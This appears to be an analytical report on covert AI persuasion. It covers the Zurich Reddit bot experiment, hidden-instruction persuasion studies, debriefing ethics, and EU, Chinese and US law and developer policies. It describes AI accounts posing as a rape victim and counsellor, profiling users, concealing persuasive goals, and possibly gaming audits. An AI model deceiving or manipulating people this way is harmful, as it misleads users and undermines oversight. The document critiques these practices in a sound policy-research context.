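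Software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. In all three conditions, the models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model picked the best, and an account posted it after at least ten minutes.

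According to the draft, a researcher checked every comment for harmful content. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of what passed this check. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment described being sexually abused at 15, in the first person and in some detail.

The personalized replies earned deltas 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent and the fine-tuned ones 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human comments. These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They cover only 478 posts, because the researchers left out those that had since disappeared. The human figure comes from people who chose to comment rather than people assigned to reply. The experiment also didn't vary the invented identities, so it can't show whether the arguments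 or the false life stories earned the deltas.

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee first saw the project in April 2024, as the only one of four studies to use AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The moderators say that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting it. The draft nevertheless states that the committee approved the study. The university says the lead researcher left in September 2024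 and began the experiment only afterwards.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands". The researchers then apologized and decided not to publish. They withdrew the draft, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a saved copy. The results therefore still circulate, but without the data or peer review others would need to check them.

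### Testing the researchers' defence

Ethics committees normally require informed consent. American federal rules let them waive it if the study poses minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also explain the study to participants afterwards (debriefing). These rules did not bind a team in Zurich, but they are a reasonable test of its defence.

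The researchers argued that posters on this forum ask for arguments against their views. This makes the experiment less intrusive than slipping politics into a conversation about baseball. But the posters had asked for arguments from people, on a forum that bans undisclosed AI, and they had not asked anyone to profile them. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand. The moderators also say they would have refused this study, which is a reason not to assume that members would have consented.

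A report in the AI Incident Database quotes the researchers as saying that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". That defends what the comments argued for, but not how they argued for it. A rape survivor who confides in an apparent fellow survivor can be hurt even if the reply recommends nothing harmful. The experiment could also harm the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't.

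The researchers' best argument is that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. It might have changed how people replied, although an AI label made little difference to persuasion in several later experiments. But at most this argument justifies hiding that an AI wrote the comments, not inventing a rape survivor. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives nobody, but researchers can't use it to learn whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

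As a compromise, the researchers could have invited members, with the moderators' agreement, to join a study in which AI would write some of the replies they received over the next few months. They could have banned invented biographies and told participants at the end which replies came from AI. Fewer people would have taken part, and they would have been warier, but the researchers could still have compared their three methods.

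Debriefing was the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers wrote to the moderators, who then announced the study to members and listed accounts for them to look up. People who had only read the threads may never find out that the stories in them were false.

### Realism with consent

The experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks shows how realistic a study can be even when participants consent to it. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, but not what it would be about or how they would encounter it. An alert system notified the team of sensitive or unsafe conversations. In the earlier test on social media and mental health, the chatbot's hidden instruction also required it to stop advocating if a user showed any sign of distress.

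The warning may have made participants more resistant. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a paragraph about AI's power to persuade reduced attitude change by between a quarter and a half. If the consent form had the same effect for all eight weeks, the covert arguments would have been at most about twice as effective without it. They would still have been far less persuasive than one overt conversation, so asking for consent probably didn't change the main conclusion.

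Eight weeks after the social media test, however, people who had received the one-sided version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The paper's ethics statement describes consent and safety alerts but no debriefing. Researchers who give people a slanted picture of the evidence owe them a correction, even if the effect is small.

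Costello and colleagues corrected the people their chatbots had persuaded of conspiracy theories. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had read beforehand that its information might not be accurate. Before the corrective conversation, they had to confirm they understood that they had probably been exposed to false claims. The correcting model was given the whole first conversation and the persuading model's instructions.

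### Whether debriefing undoes the effect

On average, this correction more than reversed the rise in belief. But the researchers measured belief straight afterwards, so they can't say whether the correction lasted. Arguing for one theory had also raised trust in AI and belief in other theories that never came up in the conversation. The study doesn't report measuring either of these after the correction.

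A correction may be harder when there is no false claim to rebut. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, from 1 to 9. For each act, the participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For half of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the rest, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

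| Chatbot's aim | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but chance could easily explain the changes between the second and third ratings. The lasting effect is also probably smaller than the table suggests. When people rate something again, very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. After the neutral chats, ratings that had started above 5 barely moved during the session but fell clearly over the next two weeks. Some of the lasting change would therefore have happened without persuasion, and the paper doesn't show how much.

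Teng and colleagues describe no debriefing, so we can't tell whether one would have worked. Telling participants about the hidden instructions on the first day would have spoiled the measurement two weeks later, which is why researchers may delay a debriefing. A future study could debrief a random half of participants immediately, question everyone again after two weeks and then debrief the rest. That delay would be acceptable for mild disagreements about office favouritism, but not for false medical claims.

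The aim of a debriefing on a moral or political question is also unclear. Researchers can tell someone that a conspiracy theory is false, but if a study had persuaded the resident to support the congestion charge, they couldn't tell her that the charge is wrong. Pushing her back towards her old opinion would be a second attempt at persuasion. They could show her the chatbot's instructions and the best arguments on the other side, then let her decide.

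### Human-subjects rules, platform terms and personal data

The American rules on human subjects apply to federally funded research, and many universities extend them to all their research. They cover studies in which researchers interact with people or use identifiable private information about them, so collecting public posts often falls outside them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9 percent of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review. The Zurich team went beyond collecting posts by replying to people to try to change their minds.

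The rules also exempt some low-risk studies from most requirements. One exemption covers brief, harmless interventions on adults who agree in advance. If researchers will deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose, participants must first agree to take part knowing that they will be unaware of it or misled. MIT exempted the conspiracy experiments, and Yale and Columbia exempted the study of basic income. Neither paper says which exemption applied. Eight weeks of hidden arguments would be hard to describe as a brief intervention.

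Reddit's terms require users to follow its own rules and those of each forum, and they ban misleading impersonation. Researchers who break these terms can be banned or sued. The terms protected something members valued in this case, but platform terms are a poor guide to ethics in general, since a platform could also use them to block research that embarrasses it.

Data protection law matters when a model infers personal traits. The European Union gives special protection to information that reveals ethnicity or political opinions, and its highest court ruled in 2022 that this includes information that reveals them indirectly. Swiss law has a similar category. Exceptions exist for research with safeguards and for facts that people have plainly made public themselves. The second exception fits someone who writes "I'm a conservative" much better than someone whose politics a model has guessed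 from a hundred comments about other things.

The Zurich team falsely told its profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent", according to the instruction published by 404 Media. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling raised concerns, but that her office first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible. Replies personalized using the profiles did only about one percentage point better than generic ones.

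### Publishing what works

A paper that explains how to make a chatbot more persuasive also shows people how to misuse one. Velez and colleagues printed their covert instruction in full, as did Teng and colleagues. This probably does little harm, because a campaign could write something similar in an afternoon, and the covert arguments about basic income hardly worked. Other researchers need the wording to repeat the experiments, and auditors can use it to learn what hidden persuasion looks like.

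The case for withholding something is stronger when it is expensive to make. Few campaigns, for example, could collect the tens of thousands of conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. Researchers could describe such a method and its results but share the trained model only with people who have a good reason to study it.

The moderators of r/changemyview had a different objection to publication, arguing that it would reward the researchers for breaking the rules and encourage others to do the same. That is a good reason to deny the researchers a prestigious article, but less clearly a reason to keep the findings from everyone else, especially since withholding them can't undo what the experiment did to the people affected.

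### If only companies run the tests

Companies can experiment on far more people than any university can, usually without review by an outside ethics committee. Swissinfo notes that Facebook was heavily criticized in 2014 for secretly altering thousands of users' news feeds to see how it affected their moods. If universities stopped running persuasion experiments, the public would learn only what companies chose to disclose, and a company that found a hidden instruction effective would have little reason to disclose it.

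Outsiders can't insert instructions into ChatGPT or Claude for a random half of users, so Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot service. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but defend experiments conducted openly. Companies could let outside researchers run such experiments on their chatbots with users who volunteer, under a plan published in advance and with a guaranteed right to report the results. A company could still refuse access to a study it expected to dislike, so researchers would still need independent services.

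## What do laws and developers' own rules require?

Suppose the congestion-charge campaign's chatbot begins every conversation by stating that it is an AI, but conceals its system prompt's instruction to win the resident's vote. As of December 2026, laws in the European Union and several American states require some version of that opening statement, but few require the campaign to reveal the instruction. Advertising law and model developers' policies come closest to requiring this, though a campaign can often avoid both.

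### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques or, in the wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". To establish a breach, an authority has to show that:

- someone sold the system, put it into service or used it;
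- it used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique;
- the aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- this led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision caused significant harm to them or to others, or was reasonably likely to.

The campaign's concealed aim could count as a deceptive technique. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully" in the text. This matters most for companion apps. If a company's software learned by trial and error that making users feel guilty keeps them talking, the company could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told the software to do this.

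The effect on the resident's decision is harder to establish because nobody can observe how she would have voted without the chatbot. An authority would have to rely on averages from an experiment, and even Velez and colleagues, who had a control group, could only just detect the effect of their covert arguments.

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* confirms that the harm need not have happened yet and that a reasonable likelihood is enough. But the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mention in particular harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests. A yes vote wouldn't injure anyone's health, and although the charge would cost the resident money if she drives to work, it would cost her the same if the campaign had won honestly. Other residents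 would gain from it. The authority would have to take a side on the policy to call the result a harm.

It could argue instead that the deception harmed the whole electorate by depriving it of an informed choice, since the Act protects groups as well as individuals. But the Act lists impaired decisions and significant harm as separate elements, which suggests that proving one does not prove the other.

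The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, also make it depend on whether a system is likely to cause significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists their examples of systems unlikely to do so. One is a companion system designed to be engaging without manipulative or deceptive practices. Another uses subliminal techniques to encourage people to stop smoking, so a technique that bypasses people's reason can stay legal if it benefits them.

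The ban fits the campaign much less well than it would fit a chatbot that talks a lonely user into handing over his savings. National authorities can fine offenders up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

### Disclosure in the EU

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider of a system that talks directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the conversation. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, so a campaign that builds a chatbot on another company's model may itself be the provider. An opening statement that the chatbot is an AI satisfies Article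 50(1), which does not require the provider to disclose the chatbot's instructions.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems would require more. Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a leaflet round, but that exemption would not cover the chatbot because the resident talks to it herself. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, keep logs and technical documentation, and arrange for human oversight. An inspector could then obtain the campaign's instructions, although the resident still could not. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

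The EU law that comes closest to requiring disclosure of intent is Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as one, names its sponsor and states which election or referendum it concerns. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that when the advertiser uses personal data to decide who sees the advertisement, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic used to select them. The regulation bans targeting political advertisements online through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as political opinions.

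Rauchfleisch and Jungherr state that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. A court might disagree, because the legal definition covers messages spread "by any means" that are designed to influence a referendum. But most of the duties fall on firms that sell advertising services, and a chatbot on the campaign's own website may not involve one. An advertisement inviting residents to use the chatbot would clearly need the label, so a resident who clicked on it could find out who was behind the conversation.

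The campaign would also struggle to place that advertisement, because Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025. Both companies blamed the regulation.

The AI Act also puts duties on the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce these since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Its signatories, who include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, must examine four risks in every such model:

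- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over AI;
- harmful manipulation.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It emphasises long exchanges in which people can't detect the influence. Signatories must test whether their models can manipulate people this way, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office. The burden falls on companies that can afford large experiments. The code would hardly affect a campaign in one city, which reaches few people and needs only competent arguments from the model.

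### China's rules on humanlike services

China regulates humanlike behaviour more directly. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the country's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the final text on 10 April. A draft from December 2025 proposed that providers tell users prominently that they were talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours, and let them leave easily. It also proposed banning emotional manipulation.

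The final measures are narrower than the draft. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, they apply only to services that provide sustained emotional interaction, not to customer service bots or productivity tools. Providers must assess the safety of their service and report to the provincial authorities before launch. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* adds that they must do so again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

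Companion apps that beg users to stay are an obvious target for these measures. A chatbot that argues about traffic for ten minutes is probably outside them, whether or not it discloses its instructions, but it would probably fall within them if it had been the resident's friend for months before it mentioned the charge. Drawing the line there is sensible, because nobody has yet tested how far a companion could shift its user's politics. Even where these measures don't apply, China's general rules on generative AI heavily restrict political content, so nobody there is free to run such a campaign.

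### American state laws

US states have written most of the country's rules on chatbots. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, comes closest to the campaign's case. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and influence a vote or a sale. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is exempt from liability. Because the campaign's bot does so in its first sentence, the campaign isn't liable under this law, however one-sided the rest of the conversation is.

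California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have restricted the unpredictable rewards some apps use to keep people engaged.

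Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to make similar disclosures to all users, including adults, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Maine forbids businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they tell the consumer it is not.

Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose sales intent as well as identity. Since May 2025, a mental health chatbot that promotes a product must identify the promotion as advertising and disclose any business arrangement behind it. The same rule could work outside mental health. For example, a legislature could apply it to an assistant that someone has paid to favour one side of a referendum.

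Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints concern delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence, not political persuasion. A victory for the states would make developers more careful about what their chatbots tell vulnerable users. But such suits usually rest on consumer-protection law, which covers trade, so they would pose little risk to a campaign group that sells nothing.

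### Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what any of these laws can do, but courts have not settled how far it protects text generated by a language model. The best-known ruling is a May 2025 order from a federal court in Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the characters' words were protected speech.

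Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the company had not explained why a language model's words should count as speech. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, and she allowed product-liability claims only over defects in the app, not over the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning, and a trial judge's order does not bind other judges.

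The order would be of little help against the campaign. Nobody at Character.AI decided what the character would write to Garcia's son, whereas the campaign chose a conclusion and wrote instructions to get it across, much as it would write a leaflet. A court would probably treat the result as the campaign's own speech on a question before the voters, the kind of speech American courts protect most strongly.

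Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how much disclosure a legislature could demand. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a local school tax. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it let Congress require the sponsors of certain broadcast election advertisements to identify themselves, because this helps voters judge what they hear. A law requiring a campaign group to put its name on a chatbot would resemble the requirement in *Citizens United*, but requiring the group to publish the chatbot's system prompt would go further, because it would also reveal the group's strategy.

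Bans have fared worse in court than disclosure requirements. California prohibited materially deceptive AI-generated or altered content about candidates in the months around an election. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of that law in October 2024 and struck it down the following year. He also objected to the label it required on parody, which would have filled the plaintiff's whole screen. A legislature that wants chatbots to carry a notice should therefore keep that notice short.

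### How developers treat persuasion as a danger

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a possible reason not to release a model. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models' ability to act autonomously. A model about as persuasive as typical human writing rated medium, and one as effective as a "country-wide change agent" rated high. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that still rated high after safeguards.

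In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Models have since out-persuaded champion debaters, which is well beyond what the medium rating described. We can't tell whether they would have reached the high rating, because nobody has defined how persuasive a country-wide change agent is. That vagueness was a better reason to improve the threshold than to remove it, since a finding that a model is extraordinarily persuasive no longer triggers any action under the framework.

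Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists abilities that call for extra safeguards. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm on a large scale. Google DeepMind described this work as exploratory. Like the EU's code, the threshold is meant for national crises and mass fraud, so persuasion about a city's traffic policy is unlikely to reach it.

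### What developers let a campaign do

The rules on everyday use affect the campaign more. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits them from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group (OpenAI, 2025). No customer can override this rule. A model may write a candidate's speech addressed to everybody, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

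The rule applies even when a 41-year-old father describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments for the other side without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The rule also bars the campaign from making one case to drivers and another to cyclists. This would make its messages only slightly less persuasive, since personalization adds very little.

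OpenAI's confidentiality rules protect the campaign's secret better than they protect the resident's interests. By default, the model keeps a deployer's instructions private. If the resident asks whether it has been told to argue for the charge, it should decline to confirm or deny this rather than lie. The model must not quietly follow instructions in a way that would mislead her, but OpenAI makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential, so the campaign only has to add that marking to its prompt. Another rule forbids the model from steering users by omitting viewpoints or concealing relevant facts, but it applies only when the model pursues its own agenda, and here the agenda is the campaign's.

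OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organized around five values, one of which is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains the default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because they would probably like to hear it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's red lines, which include a refusal to let anyone use its models for manipulation at scale, are also the same. A campaign can therefore still instruct the model to write one-sided arguments, and the new emphasis on human agency does not clearly oblige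 the model to disclose that instruction.

OpenAI accepts a stricter limit for its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company not to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT's users will not get the kind of responses Grok's users got in May 2025. But they can't check whether OpenAI is keeping it, because they can't see the system messages.

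OpenAI also restricts humanlike behaviour that most laws permit. Under its October 2025 rules, a model can be warm to a lonely user, but it should not say that it wishes it could hold them or that talking to them makes it happy. It must not encourage a relationship that weakens the user's desire for human company. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI clarified what kinds of relationship are appropriate with teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

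OpenAI's usage policies, which bind customers rather than models, are a larger problem for the campaign. They prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. A GPT model might well write the arguments when asked, but OpenAI could then close the campaign's account.

Anthropic had a similar ban until September 2025. Its usage policy now allows ordinary political writing but forbids deceptive campaigning, targeting voters, and sending voters mass messages that hide that they are AI-generated. Chatbots that serve the public must disclose that they are AI. So the campaign could use Claude to argue openly for the charge, but a chatbot that posed as a neutral guide to the referendum would probably break the rule against deception. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows deployers to keep a system prompt confidential, but Claude is not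 supposed to deny that one exists, so the resident could learn that the chatbot had instructions but not what they were.

Models do not always follow these rules. *SpecEval (2025)* audited 16 models against their developers' written standards, using a model from each developer to judge that developer's models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied in 79 percent of cases on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent against Anthropic's own principles. Both models are now old, and a company's model may judge the same company's models too leniently, so these figures are a poor measure of present compliance. They show, however, that a published rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. A campaign that wants to avoid the rules can also download an open model and run it on its own computers, where no developer can close its account.

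### The same chatbot under each set of rules

The table assumes that the chatbot admits to being an AI, argues for the charge and hides its instructions.

| Rules | What they forbid | What the campaign must disclose | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Manipulation or deception likely to cause significant harm | That it is an AI | The instructions, and deception without provable harm |
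| EU rules on political advertising | Online targeting by profiles of sensitive data | The sponsor and the referendum, in advertisements | Probably a chatbot on the campaign's own website |
| China's measures | Probably nothing here, without sustained emotional interaction | Probably nothing here | Left to China's general rules on AI and political content |
| California's bot law | Posing as human to influence a vote | That it is a bot | Everything after that disclosure |
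| OpenAI's rules | Political campaigning by customers, and manipulation of chosen groups | Nothing about confidential instructions | Requests the company doesn't detect |
| Anthropic's rules | Deceptive campaigning and voter targeting | That it is an AI | Open advocacy with a confidential prompt |

### Identity disclosure

A duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI is easy to meet and to check, and free-speech objections to it are weak because it requires stating only one undisputed fact. But it does little to protect people who already know what they are talking to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the EU's label design in the week before Article 50 took effect and found no detectable effect on persuasion.

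This is a poor reason to repeal the duty. It still stops a campaign from passing its chatbot off as a volunteer called Emily, and that deception is wrong whether or not it changes any votes. But legislatures would be mistaken to treat the label as protection against persuasion. Requiring only a label may also make things slightly worse, if campaigns can answer every complaint by pointing to it.

### Intent disclosure

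Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that showing people a chatbot's instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 issues they tested, though they had chosen issues on which people were fairly easy to persuade. They suggest using the EU's political advertising rules as a model, and argue that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit.

An American legislature could not safely require the notice they tested, because it quoted the chatbot's prompt, including the order to conceal the goal. Forcing a campaign to publish its prompt is like forcing it to publish its canvassers' script, and after *McIntyre* a court might well refuse to allow it. It would be much easier to defend a law that required only a single sentence, such as "This chatbot belongs to the campaign for the congestion charge and will argue for a yes vote."

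The version of intent disclosure that courts are most likely to accept has the least evidence that it reduces persuasion. It doesn't mention that the chatbot was told to conceal its goal, and that detail may be what made people wary. Naming the chatbot's side also made no clear difference in Orchinik and Rand's experiment.

Requiring a chatbot to disclose its purpose may still be worthwhile, because disclosure isn't only meant to make it less persuasive. A resident who knows which side the chatbot is on can look for the other side's case, even if she finds the chatbot convincing. But the rule would also apply to honest persuaders. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments may want to use chatbots to inform people. If a health department had to disclose the purpose of a chatbot that answers doubts about vaccines, it might persuade fewer people and lose some of their goodwill, even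 if everything the chatbot said was true.

A US executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral, and lets suppliers show this partly by disclosing the system prompt. A government can attach such conditions to its own purchases far more easily than it can impose them on a campaign group.

### Audits

A disclosure rule can't catch a company that secretly slants a general assistant, because a company willing to do that would also lie in the disclosure. Outside audits using repeated test questions, as Velez and colleagues propose, are well suited to detecting such a slant. A handful of assistants have most of the users, anyone can collect their answers, and a slant large enough to matter in an election should appear in those answers. Audits would work poorly for campaign chatbots, since thousands of small groups could each run one for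 a month.

The legal risk of an audit depends on who conducts it. Outside researchers can question a chatbot without forcing the company to say anything, but a state that demands reports is on weaker legal ground. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define contested categories such as hate speech and disinformation. An official auditor would also have to decide what counts as a neutral answer on immigration, and the winners of the next election would inherit that power. Independent auditors with a legal right of access seem safer than a public body that certifies neutrality. They would need that access because a company could recognize an outsider's test questions and have its chatbot answer them flawlessly.

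### Bans

A general ban on persuasive chatbots would prevent some manipulation, but it would also stop a few residents who can't afford canvassers from using chatbots to make their case, and it would prohibit chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. An American court would almost certainly strike it down. European law allows more restrictions on speech if they are proportionate, but a ban would be hard to justify as proportionate because chatbots have had small effects in ordinary use.

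Narrow bans are easier to justify because they target conduct that is always dishonest. The Supreme Court remarked in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how and when to vote. California already makes it illegal to pass a bot off as human to win a vote. The clearest gap in the law concerns assistants that present themselves as impartial while someone pays or orders them to favour one side. Banning this would still let the campaign argue as hard as it likes, provided that the resident knows whose chatbot she is talking to. Enforcing the ban also wouldn't require deciding whether the charge is good for her, which is the difficulty with the EU's ban on manipulation.
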